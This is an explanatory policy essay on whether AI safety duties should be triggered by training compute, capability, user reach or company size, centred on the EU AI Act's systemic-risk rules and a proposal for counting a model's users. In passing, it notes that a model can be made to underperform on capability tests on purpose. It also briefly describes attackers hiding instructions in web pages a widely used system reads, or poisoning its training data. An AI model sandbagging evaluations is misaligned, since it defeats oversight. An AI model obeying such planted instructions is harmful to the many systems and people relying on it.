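# Should AI Safety Obligations Depend on How Many People Use a Model or on How Capable It Is?

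## What a safety obligation can be tied to

Laws on AI safety rarely put the same duties on every developer. Legislators set a trigger, a measurable condition that brings a model, service or company under the law, and developers who fall short of it owe little or nothing extra. Choosing a trigger is difficult because it means deciding which developers should owe more. Suppose one developer has a model that is ordinary by current standards, but 300 million people use it every week, for recipes and homework but also for advice about their health, money and marriages. Another developer has a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest level of capability of its time, and lets only thirty organisations use it.

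A law based on the number of users would apply to the first developer but not the second, and a law based on capability would do the reverse. Most rules written so far for advanced models are instead based on the amount of computation used in training.

### Four things a trigger can measure

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Rishi Bommasani, Scott Singer and colleagues wrote for a state working group, describes a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. Such rules are common in other fields of law. US banks with $250 billion or more in assets get closer supervision from the Federal Reserve, and employers with ten or fewer workers are exempt from some record-keeping on injuries. The quantity is usually an easily measured proxy for something harder to measure. Regulators can check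 a bank's assets, for example, even though a bank does not suddenly become dangerous at $250 billion. For AI, the main candidates for this quantity are training compute, tested capability, reach and the size of the company.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100 processor running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. Reaching 10²⁵, the level at which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, would take about 53,000 of those processors running for a week. Compute is a proxy for capability and, less directly, for risk. The case for using it rests on scaling laws, which are measured regularities between training compute and model performance. A developer can also estimate compute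 before training starts, and the company that rents out the chips can verify it without learning how the model works.

The link between compute and capability has loosened, though. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. It could beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations in a California bill vetoed that year. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to make the o1 models reason before answering, and such models do better with more computing time per question, which a count of training operations leaves out. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask whether the count should include failed training runs or the compute used to generate synthetic training data.

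Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, McCandlish added that relying on that threshold alone had left the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. That would cover more of its own models, but training compute would remain a flawed proxy for capability, and the next gain in efficiency will make the new threshold less effective too. Heim and Koessler pointed out in 2024 that lowering the threshold keeps it at the same level of capability but also brings in start-ups and academics who can now afford to cross it. There is no obvious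 technical replacement. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model predicts text, but notes that it doesn't account for the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards.

A capability threshold is a level of tested ability, such as skill at finding software flaws, above which duties apply. It is a more direct measure of danger than compute, but it is still a proxy, because the harm a hacking model can do also depends on how many people want to attack and how well others defend. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set capability thresholds in their safety frameworks, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. Governments have mostly not set them, mainly because people often learn what a model can do only after training or even releasing it, as Belfield explains in *Domestic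 frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Tests are also better at finding an ability than at ruling one out, and a developer can pick easy tests or have the model underperform on purpose.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that if finding a dangerous ability brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look. This is a strong objection to using capability as the only trigger, but it matters much less where another trigger already requires the company to run the tests.

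A capability threshold can also be set relative to the best current models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, defines frontier AI as any general-purpose model or system that is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. This threshold rises automatically as the field advances. The drawback is that a model can drop out of scope because a rival released something better, even though the model's own capabilities haven't changed.

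Reach is the number of people who directly interact with a model or service in a given period. It stands in for exposure, the number of people a fault could affect. But reach leaves out people affected indirectly, such as an applicant who loses a job interview because an employer's software used a model to rank candidates.

An entity-based trigger depends on features of the company, such as its revenue or research spending, instead of on a single model. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording that would cover any developer spending more than $1 billion in a calendar year on research and development of general AI models. Spending is a proxy for the ability both to build frontier models and to bear the cost of complying. Companies change more slowly than models do, so the threshold needs updating less often. A firm might split itself up to stay below it, but courts have long experience with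 that tactic. A harder problem is that a spending trigger would miss small developers if dangerous abilities spread to them. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede this and say they have no very good answer.

Heim and Koessler ranked a range of possible metrics, calling the result a first pass. Company size was not among them. Their scores for the other three were these:

| | Training compute | Capability tests | Number of users |
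|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with risk | Medium | Medium to high | High for some risks, low for others |
| Ease of measurement | High | Medium | High |
| Difficulty of evasion | High | Low to medium | High |
| Available before training | Yes | No | No |
| Available before release | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Need for updating | Medium | Medium | High |

The compute column is the most outdated, for the reasons shown in Anthropic's figures. Heim and Koessler suggested supplementing compute with capability tests to catch the most capable models, and with user numbers to catch the most widely used ones.

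### What the duties are

Crossing a trigger can bring different obligations. The usual ones are to assess and reduce a model's risks, test it, let in an independent auditor, report serious incidents to an authority, and secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). Some laws also require companies to give outside researchers access to data. Such researchers have faced obstacles. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes terms of service that in effect threaten people with a ban for probing a model's safety, and in March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection.

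These obligations differ a good deal in how much they burden a company. A company pays for incident reporting only when an incident happens, but it pays for an audit even if the auditor finds nothing. The most burdensome example is the regime for nuclear power plants, with site licences and continuous inspection, which Ball and Ramakrishnan mention but do not endorse. How much it matters to get a trigger right depends on which obligation it imposes.

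### Why the number of users could matter

Epidemiologists faced a version of the legislator's problem decades ago. Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, compared protecting the people at highest risk of a disease with lowering the risk a little for everybody. Many people at a small risk can produce more cases than a few people at a high one, as Rose showed with Down's syndrome and the age of the mother. The risk was 0.7 per 1,000 births for mothers under 30 and 13.1 per 1,000 for those aged 40 to 44. But mothers under 30 had 78 per cent of all births, so they had 51 per cent of the cases. Mothers of 40 and over had about 1 per cent of births and 13 per cent of the cases.

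Rose concluded that a measure that does a population a lot of good offers little to each person who takes part, and he called this the prevention paradox. Similarly, if a fault in the model with 300 million users seriously harms one user in a million each year, it harms about 300 people a year. Each user has little reason to worry about it, and a developer who checks a few thousand conversations before release will very probably miss it.

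Whether the pattern holds for a given harm is an empirical question. It holds for dementia. *How many future dementia cases would be missed*, by Walsh, Wallace and colleagues, used 29 years of follow-up data and found that most future cases will come from people at normal risk. But the pattern can fail for other harms. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population*, a study of ways to reduce smoking, notes that targeting people at high risk can be more efficient when many of the cases arise among them. This would apply to a chatbot if nearly all the serious harm fell on users already in a mental health crisis. The total number of users would then be a poor guide to the harm unless we also knew how many of them were in crisis.

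Rose also pointed out that the hardest cause to find is one that everybody is exposed to. If everyone smoked twenty cigarettes a day, researchers comparing the sick with the healthy would conclude that lung cancer was genetic. Researchers studying how a chatbot affects people need a comparison group who do not use it, and as the product spreads, fewer such people remain the longer the researchers wait for access to data.

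Apart from making small risks add up, reach matters because many other systems can come to depend on one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a system that hundreds of millions of people, businesses and government agencies rely on, with billions of dollars of commerce passing through it daily. An attacker who hides instructions in web pages that the system reads, or who slips malicious text into its training data, could make many other systems fail. This could do great damage even if the model had no dangerous abilities of its own. Ball and Ramakrishnan want to base legal obligations on a company's spending, yet the danger they describe comes from how widely the system is deployed.

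### Why capability could matter with few users or none

Rose could add up cases of a disease because each counts as one, but wrong advice about a medicine and an attack on a power grid are harder to add together. The vetoed California bill was aimed at "critical harms", outcomes with mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. A single successful use of a model might be enough to cause one, even if only thirty organisations use the model and only one of them is careless or malicious.

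Some harms do not require any public users. A thief could copy the weights before release. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a foreign government stealing a powerful algorithmic secret from a developer with poor security, and a developer using an unreleased model to trade on financial markets. Heim and Koessler expect the number of users to correlate with accidents and, to some extent, misuse, but perhaps not with theft before release or with misalignment, which is a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend.

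Regulators in other industries set limits on the probability of rare disasters. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not occur more than once in a billion flight-hours. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) want AI companies to work towards similar limits, but found estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions. For now, they recommend defining an acceptable level of risk, using it to help set capability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on those thresholds. In this argument, capability is a temporary substitute for a probability that nobody can yet calculate reliably.

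### Who, what and when

Much of the dispute over triggers conflates three questions: who is covered, what they must do, and when the duty begins. Lawmakers need not use the same measurement to decide all three.

A safety law has to settle whom it covers and what they must do. Ball and Ramakrishnan sketch a law that covers any developer who has trained at least one model with 10²⁶ operations. It then regulates the whole company rather than just that model, including how the company guards against sabotage by its own staff. Heim and Koessler would use compute to decide who must notify the regulator and run tests, and let the test results inform which safeguards the developer needs. A legislator could impose some precautions at the compute threshold, provided the developer may drop them if they turn out to be unnecessary.

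Reach seems weakest as a trigger when it comes to timing. A duty can begin before training, before release, or after people start using the product, but a user count normally exists only at the last of these points. The Digital Services Act sets its threshold at 45 million monthly users in the EU, and by the time a service passes it, those people are already exposed. That is too late for irreversible harms. The delay matters less for harms that build up slowly, and some duties, such as incident reporting, serve little purpose until people are using the model.

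Compute has the opposite weakness. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing compute regimes and finds that all of them trigger duties by training compute and none attaches a duty to inference, which is the running of a model after training. A training compute threshold can still trigger duties that apply after release. EU developers who cross the threshold, for example, must report serious incidents, which can happen long after release. It is harder to base a duty that applies before release on the number of users, but it is sometimes possible. A company whose chatbot already has 300 million users knows roughly how many people will use its next model on the day it replaces the old one, so a legislator could use the existing count to require testing before that day.

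## The EU AI Act: a compute threshold with a reach criterion beside it

The EU AI Act already uses a compute threshold to decide which developers have extra duties, and user numbers can also count. Its rules on general-purpose AI cover models that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. Every provider, the Act's word for a developer that puts such a model on the market, has some transparency and copyright duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the European Commission, evaluate the models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

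The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Its AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### How the Act classifies a model

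Holistic AI's *Article 51* reproduces the provision that sorts models into the two groups. A model belongs to the stricter group if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Evaluators can in principle establish this with benchmarks and other technical tools, but in practice most of the sorting depends on a legal presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

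A provider can contest the presumption, but according to Technology's Legal Edge, a law blog, the Commission's guidelines require it to show from the model's capabilities that the model does not present a systemic risk. The developer with thirty client organisations would be unlikely to rebut the presumption by citing its small customer base, because that is not evidence of what the model can do.

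The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, if it finds that the model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those of a model with high-impact capabilities. Annex XIII, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists seven criteria. The first five are the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, and the results of capability tests, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use.

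The last two criteria concern reach. Criterion (f) is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU's internal market. The law presumes this once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union have access to the model. Criterion (g) is the number of registered end-users, for which the law gives no figure.

The 10,000 figure has much less force than the compute figure. A model above 10²⁵ FLOP is in the stricter group unless its provider shows otherwise, while a model with 10,000 business users meets one of seven criteria, which has no effect until the Commission decides to act. The figure also counts only businesses, so the chatbot with 300 million weekly users could fall short of it if nearly all of them are private individuals. Only criterion (g) would then apply. Annex XIII does not specify how many end-users are enough, or whether to include people who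 have no account or who use the model through another company's product. A separate proposal for counting a model's users addresses these questions.

The best-developed argument for designating a particular model is about capability. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the European Commission could designate ESM3, a protein model, even though its training took about 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. The argument rests partly on the model's unusual inputs and outputs, and Annex XIII gives biological sequences as an example of those. Similarly, the Commission considers that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for AI agents.

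*Article 52* requires the European Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk. No such list appears to be public as of early December 2026, and there is no public record of a designation based on reach.

### Whether reach is enough by itself

It is unclear whether the Commission could designate a model for its reach alone, because the Act contains two inconsistent accounts of systemic risk. One is in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles. Recital 110 describes systemic risk as growing with a model's capabilities and its reach. Under *Recital 111*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a model should count as presenting systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities or "significant impact on the internal market due to its reach", so a model with ordinary capabilities would qualify if it had enough users.

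The other account is the definition in Article 3(65), which counts a risk as systemic only if it is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the Union market and be able to spread at scale across the value chain, the companies that build on a model and sell to one another. Reach appears in this definition only as one way that a risk from high capability can affect the market. EU courts use recitals to interpret a law but do not let them override its articles, so Article 3(65) should prevail over a conflicting recital.

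Much then depends on the word "specific". Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, consider three readings:

- The whole category of risk must be unique to the most advanced models. This would exclude a great deal, since older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation.
- The level of risk must be significantly higher in the most advanced models than in others.
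- The risk need only come from abilities that the most advanced models have, even if other models share them. Producing text would be enough.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer the third reading but conclude that the second is correct, because the Act ties high-impact capabilities to compute and advanced benchmark results. Those measures would make little sense for abilities that nearly every model has.

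The second reading matters a great deal for widely used models. According to Hacker and colleagues, a risk that is roughly the same in advanced and less advanced models does not count as systemic, even if it is high in absolute terms. For example, if a two-year-old chatbot and a frontier model give dangerous advice about medicines equally often, the risk on this reading is not specific to high-impact capabilities, however many people take the advice.

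There is still an argument that reach matters. Article 51 allows designation for equivalent "impact" as well as equivalent capabilities, and a presumption about 10,000 business users would be pointless if reach could never affect the outcome. The safest reading is probably that a large number of users can be decisive for a model close to the frontier, but cannot justify designating one that is plainly ordinary. No court seems to have had occasion to rule on this.

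EU institutions have so far leaned towards capability. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines, which PPC Land (2025) reproduced, describe systemic risks as "specific to the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, summarises the law as regulating general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

The final Code of Practice, which experts drew up to help providers comply, also dates from July 2025 and gives reach a minor role. According to Hacker and colleagues, Appendix 1 of the Code repeats the essential attributes of a systemic risk from Article 3(65) and adds several "contributing characteristics", including that the risk depends on reach, depends on capability, develops fast or is hard to reverse. These characteristics help a provider decide which risks to analyse in a model that the law already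 covers, but they do not extend the law to more models.

The Code also specifies four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation is the closest to the harms a popular chatbot's advice might do. The list omits discrimination and large-scale falsehoods, though a provider might still identify them in the more general search for risks that the Code requires. So even the provider of a popular chatbot above 10²⁵ FLOP could satisfy much of the Code without examining whether the same mediocre advice is reaching millions of people.

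Hacker and colleagues think the definition is a mistake. They point to non-frontier image models that people have used to make sexualised images of others without consent, a serious harm that did not require advanced capabilities. They accept that a legislator may have good reasons to limit duties to some developers, such as sparing small firms, keeping the rule clear or saving the regulator's time. But they want the Act to present this as a policy choice and stop implying that other models cannot cause systemic risk.

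A defender of the Act could answer that risks common to all models belong in rules that apply to all models, or to particular uses. Heim and Koessler roughly agree. They think most requirements in a full framework for AI should not depend on training compute, and that other regulation can partly deal with dangerous low-compute models. This answer works well for software that ranks job applicants, because the use is known in advance. It is less convincing for a general chatbot, because users decide in each conversation whether to use it as a tutor or a doctor.

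### How compute became the presumption

The final weeks of negotiation in 2023 help explain why the Act has both kinds of criterion. The European Parliament wanted binding requirements for foundation models, which developers adapt to many uses. The Commission and Spain, which held the presidency of the member states' Council, had both proposed two tiers of duties. France, Germany and Italy wanted "mandatory self-regulation" with few requirements.

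Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* reported that the three countries still did not support the Spanish approach as ambassadors prepared to meet on 1 December. Talks with the Parliament were due five days later and could have been the last round. Industry was also divided. The French developer Mistral AI complained about the burden of compliance, while an alliance of small and medium-sized technology firms wanted requirements on foundation models.

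That same day, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) published *Towards compromise* (2023), a proposal by Rishi Bommasani and four colleagues that also had two tiers. All commercial providers would register their models and publish basic information about them. A model would enter the upper tier once it had shown significant impact in society, and its provider would then have to undergo outside audits, conduct adversarial testing, take cybersecurity measures and report adverse events.

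Bommasani and colleagues argued that impact is the core reason for a government to scrutinise a model at all. They wanted the law to state the principle and leave the number to the AI Office, which could change it quickly. For the measurement itself they suggested seven surrogates:

| Surrogate for impact | How a regulator could obtain it |
|---|---|
| Customers or entities paying for the model | Providers should already know |
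| Downstream AI applications | Cooperation with distributors, or market surveillance |
| Downstream high-risk AI systems | Linked registration of models and high-risk systems |
| Total users of all downstream systems | Cooperation with distributors, or market surveillance |
| Total users of downstream high-risk systems | Linked registration |
| High-risk areas that those systems cover | Linked registration |
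| Queries to the model | Cooperation with distributors, or market surveillance |

All seven measure use, not harm, so the proposal would in practice have based the upper tier on exposure. But three count only high-risk systems, their users or the areas they cover. This partly solves the problem with a plain user count, in which a person asking for a recipe counts the same as a person whose loan application depends on the model.

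The main weakness was that most of the measurements did not yet exist. Linked registration would have required every provider of a high-risk system to declare which foundation models it used. Bommasani and colleagues compared this with citations between scientific papers, which let anyone trace the influence of a paper released for free. They did not suggest a level for the threshold, because too little was known about how much people used each model. They also accepted that the law might mention other measures, in case nobody could measure impact well enough by 2025 or 2026.

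The compute threshold did not require a new register. The provisional agreement, in Algolia's *Article 52a*, already contained the presumption at 10²⁵ FLOP, and a US executive order of October 2023 had used the same kind of threshold, at 10²⁶, for reporting requirements. Recital 111 justifies the EU's choice by calling compute one of the relevant approximations for capability at the time. It describes the figure as an initial threshold that should change as algorithms and hardware improve.

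The final Act kept Spain's two tiers and made compute the main criterion. It put the numbers of business users and end-users in the annex. Criterion (f) resembles the first of the Stanford measures, but it is only a factor for the Commission to consider, whereas Bommasani and colleagues had wanted impact to define the upper tier.

### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler gave the fullest early defence of this arrangement in 2024. They wanted a first filter to identify which models regulators should look at and to make companies spend money on understanding those models, and they didn't claim that compute measures danger. The filter has to work early and cheaply, which favours compute over user numbers. Using more compute also costs more, so a high threshold mostly spares small developers.

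They expected more capable models to attract more users and people to rely on them more heavily, so failures could do more harm. If they were right, compute is also an early proxy for reach, and a separate trigger for user numbers would add little.

This was more plausible in 2024 than it is now. Developers increasingly serve smaller models because they are faster and cheaper to run, so the most widely used model may not be the one that took the most compute to train. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, thinks OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were probably trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP because they are small. A company with a popular small model may well have a larger one above the threshold, but the Act classifies each model separately.

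Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that compute is a poor proxy for risk and that thresholds based on it may quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that this overlooked the limited function of a first filter and misrepresented the laws that use one. Their point about function is fair, because a first filter can tolerate false alarms if further tests can clear harmless models. But misses are a much more serious problem, since nobody may ever test a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

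### What a count of operations leaves out

The risk of such misses depends on how much capability developers can add without adding much compute. In 2024 Heim and Koessler thought the count should cover only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The later stages usually took around 1 per cent as much compute, and they considered it impractical to measure the total again after every adjustment. The Act instead counts all compute meant to improve the model before deployment, including compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data.

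But a small amount of later training can improve a model far more than its share of total compute suggests. Heim and Koessler themselves cited estimates that enhancements after pre-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. At the low end of that range, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP could perform like one at the EU threshold, while its official count hardly changed.

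Writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind's policy newsletter described in 2025 how far this had gone. Their main example was reasoning training, the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's o1 models. They compared GPT-4o with o1-high, which OpenAI had probably built on it. The score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rose from 48 to 77 per cent, and on the hardest problems of a mathematics benchmark it rose from 50 to 95 per cent. Part of the gain came from letting the model reason for longer when it answers. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of the compute of GPT-4o's pre-training. They estimated that the scores would barely have changed if OpenAI had used the same compute for more pre-training.

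Compute for reasoning training was also growing by a factor of about ten every three to five months, compared with a factor of four to five every year for pre-training. If reasoning training comes to make up most of the total, the Act's compute count will at least reflect that growth. But one operation of reasoning training will still add more capability than one operation of pre-training, and the Act counts them equally.

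Distillation creates a different problem, because a developer can train a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher" and so give it abilities that would have taken far more compute to produce directly. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with about 3 per cent of the original training compute. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind noted that policies typically count only the compute used to train the student. Under the Commission's guidelines, a smaller variant of a general-purpose AI model is also a general-purpose AI model. The basic duties on transparency and copyright therefore apply to the variant, but this does not by itself put it in the stricter group.

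Tools add capability after training. A model that can search the web or run code solves problems that the model alone cannot, and connecting it to those tools requires no training compute. Developers can also exploit the gaps. *Beyond Training* describes four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified for reaching frontier capabilities while staying below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using unusually large amounts of compute when the model runs.

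Despite these problems, the Epoch AI and Google DeepMind writers still supported using compute. They expected the most capable models to keep coming from the developers who spend the most, and they suggested better metrics, more testing, and rules for particular applications or whole organisations. They doubted that updating the threshold would be enough, since a new number does not help when the relation between compute and capability differs between training methods. The JRC, the European Commission's in-house research service, has done some of the groundwork by publishing six expert reports on how to classify models, one of them on compute thresholds (JRC, 2025).

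A better proxy for capability than training compute would help regulators identify capable models under the Act, but even a perfect measure of capability would not show which models people use most.

### How many models cross the threshold

A fixed threshold also catches more models every year, because developers keep spending more on training. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how fast the number would grow. They projected the total compute available for AI, assumed that developers would use 30 to 40 per cent of it to train models for release, and divided this among large and small models in the proportions of 2017 to 2023. When they ran the method on the years 2020 to 2023, the actual counts all fell within its 90 per cent intervals. These are their median forecasts, with the intervals in brackets:

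| End of year | Released models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Released models above 10²⁶ FLOP | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

At the end of 2023, when the negotiators settled on a threshold of 10²⁵, only four known models were above it. The latest detailed count, by Epoch AI, found 33 models above the threshold and another 22 that were probably below it but might not be. The newest entries date from mid-2025. A total between 33 and 55 fits a forecast of 23 models at the end of 2024 and 45 a year later, but the count is too early to confirm the forecast of 77 for the end of 2026. Many of the estimates are rough because developers often do not publish their training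 compute, and Epoch AI had to infer it from benchmark scores.

The number of models in the EU's stricter group could be higher or lower than these totals. Kumar and Manning point out that some models are available only outside the EU and that some video generators may not count as general-purpose, which would lower the number. But a company that modifies someone else's model may take on duties of its own, which could raise it.

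Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) similarly forecasts that about 30 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with a range from 10 to 80. Both forecasts extrapolate rising compute. Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP, which is a reason to expect a number in the lower part of the range.

As more models exceed the threshold, it matches the Act's definition less well, because high-impact capabilities are defined relative to the most advanced models of the day, while 10²⁵ FLOP is a fixed number. GPT-4, from 2023, is above the threshold at about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, though it is now far behind the most advanced models. The provider of a model like that could argue that it should no longer be presumed to have high-impact capabilities. If the argument succeeded, the stricter obligations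 would no longer apply to the model, even if people used it just as much as before.

One alternative is to set the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run so far (last column of the table). This would cover around 15 new models a year, a workload a regulator could plan for. It would also release older and smaller models from the obligations sooner, however many users they have.

### Whether the threshold will change

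The Commission can amend the threshold and add benchmarks, and Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It has not yet changed the threshold. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. The EU amended other parts of the Act in 2026, but Holistic AI describes the text of Article 51 as unchanged since its adoption, and *Beyond Training* still listed 10²⁵ as in force in September.

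According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note from earlier in the year listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities, and work on the systemic-risk criteria among the items it had "de-prioritised". Those criteria could give reach more weight, but it was unclear whether work on them would be delayed beyond 2026.

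The order matters because a higher compute threshold would make the reach criteria more important. The low threshold now covers some widely used models that are no longer especially capable, such as GPT-4o, which Epoch AI estimates at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On Kumar and Manning's median forecast, raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP at the end of 2026 would remove the presumption from 53 of 77 models. If one of those models had hundreds of millions of users but unremarkable capabilities, the Commission could keep it in the stricter group only by designating it. The Commission would have to decide whether criteria (f) and (g) can support the designation despite Article 3(65).

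## A proposal to count the users of a model

Annex XIII of the AI Act makes the number of registered end-users a criterion for designating a model but does not say how to count them. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method and is the most detailed design so far for a trigger based on a model's reach. The JRC published it in October 2025 as one of its six expert reports, noting that it gives its authors' opinions and not the Commission's position.

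### Small biases across millions of users

Röttger and colleagues look at risks that exist only because many people use the same model. Chatbots influence what information people see and how they see it, which can gradually change what they know and believe. The change in any one person may be trivial, but across millions of users it can affect society. Any reasonably capable model could behave as in their examples, which include arguing against AI regulation whenever someone asks about it, falling back on gender stereotypes in creative writing, treating American customs as the norm, and giving misleading answers about climate change.

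As with Rose's small risks of disease, a slanted answer that changes the mind of only one user in a thousand would change 300,000 minds among 300 million users. The effects add up because they go in the same direction. If those users were spread across hundreds of models with different slants, many of the effects would cancel out.

The study compares this with the risk from frontier capabilities, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Experts disagree about how likely and how bad those harms would be, but they could be catastrophic. Röttger and colleagues write that reach alone "does not plausibly cause catastrophes", but they think its harms are almost certainly occurring already, because so many people use these models. These harms come from ordinary use, whereas dangerous capabilities are more of a problem when somebody deliberately misuses them. Developers therefore need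 different methods to find the harms of reach, because a tester who tries to extract instructions for a weapon will not notice that a model's answers about pensions all lean the same way.

The claim that harm is already occurring is inferred from the facts that models have biases and that many people use them. Röttger and colleagues did not measure how much those biases change what people believe, which would require experiments.

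Their claim about catastrophes depends on excluding models used in critical settings such as infrastructure, healthcare and finance. Hacker and colleagues, by contrast, see a systemic risk when hundreds of applications rely on a single model, because one fault could disrupt them all at once. A user count is a poor measure of that risk, since a model inside payment software may have hardly any direct users.

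### Who counts as a user

Röttger and colleagues count only direct users, people who give a model an input and get a response. This includes someone who types a prompt or uploads a document for analysis, but not someone who reads an article a model wrote or receives email through an AI spam filter. If indirect exposure counted, nearly every internet user would be a user of every major model, and the number would be useless for telling models apart.

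The basic measure is the number of users who send more than N requests to a specific model within a time T. The study suggests a month for T. It leaves N open, but N should be above 1, so that one-off visits do not count, and low enough to include casual users. If N were 3, someone who asked four questions in June would count for June and someone who asked two would not. How a company identifies a user depends on the kind of access:

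- For a chat interface with accounts, it counts registered users.
- For a chat interface without accounts, it counts IP addresses, which identify internet connections. This is less exact, because one person may use several addresses and a whole office may share one.
- For an application programming interface (API), through which other software sends requests to the model, it counts customers. API keys would be a worse measure because one customer can create many of them.

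A weakness of the API count is that a lone researcher and a company whose app has five million users each count as one customer. Röttger and colleagues therefore want the company that runs the app to report its own users as well.

They considered methods that would not need companies to cooperate. Anyone can look up how often people have downloaded a model from Hugging Face or searched for its name, but these figures measure popularity rather than how many people in the EU used the model last month. In a survey, people could say that they use ChatGPT, but few could name the version it is running, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. A regulator would also need to survey a large sample every month or so.

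### Adding up the reports

Under the proposal, whoever makes a model available to users would have to report how many users it has, whether or not they developed it. OpenAI would report the users of its own models, and Replicate, a hosting company, would report the users of Meta's open models on its servers. An employer that runs a model on its intranet would also report, if it had enough users. Each company would send the authority a file every month with one line per model, and the authority would add up the figures for each model across all companies.

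The design needs two thresholds. The reporting threshold determines which companies must submit figures, based on the total users of all their models. Röttger and colleagues expect it to be in the thousands of users, which would cover hundreds of companies. They prefer a threshold based on users to one based on revenue or staff because a small firm can serve many people. The trigger threshold applies to one model's total users across all companies and would probably be in the millions. Even above that level, reach would be only one factor in the decision to classify a model.

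Nobody has the data to set either number yet. The study's solution is to start the reporting several months before fixing the thresholds.

An invented example shows how the sum works. A developer releases an open model, whose weights anyone can download, and four organisations offer it to people in the EU. The first has a popular chat app. The second and third are hosting firms that sell API access, and the third also has a small chat page. The fourth is a large company that runs the model on its intranet. The reporting threshold is 5,000 users, and the trigger is 3 million.

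| Organisation | Registered interface users | IP addresses | API customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app | 2,600,000 | 300,000 | – | 2,900,000 |
| Hosting firm A | – | – | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Hosting firm B | 80,000 | – | 9,000 | 89,000 |
| Company intranet | 25,000 | – | – | 25,000 |
| All | 2,705,000 | 300,000 | 15,000 | 3,020,000 |

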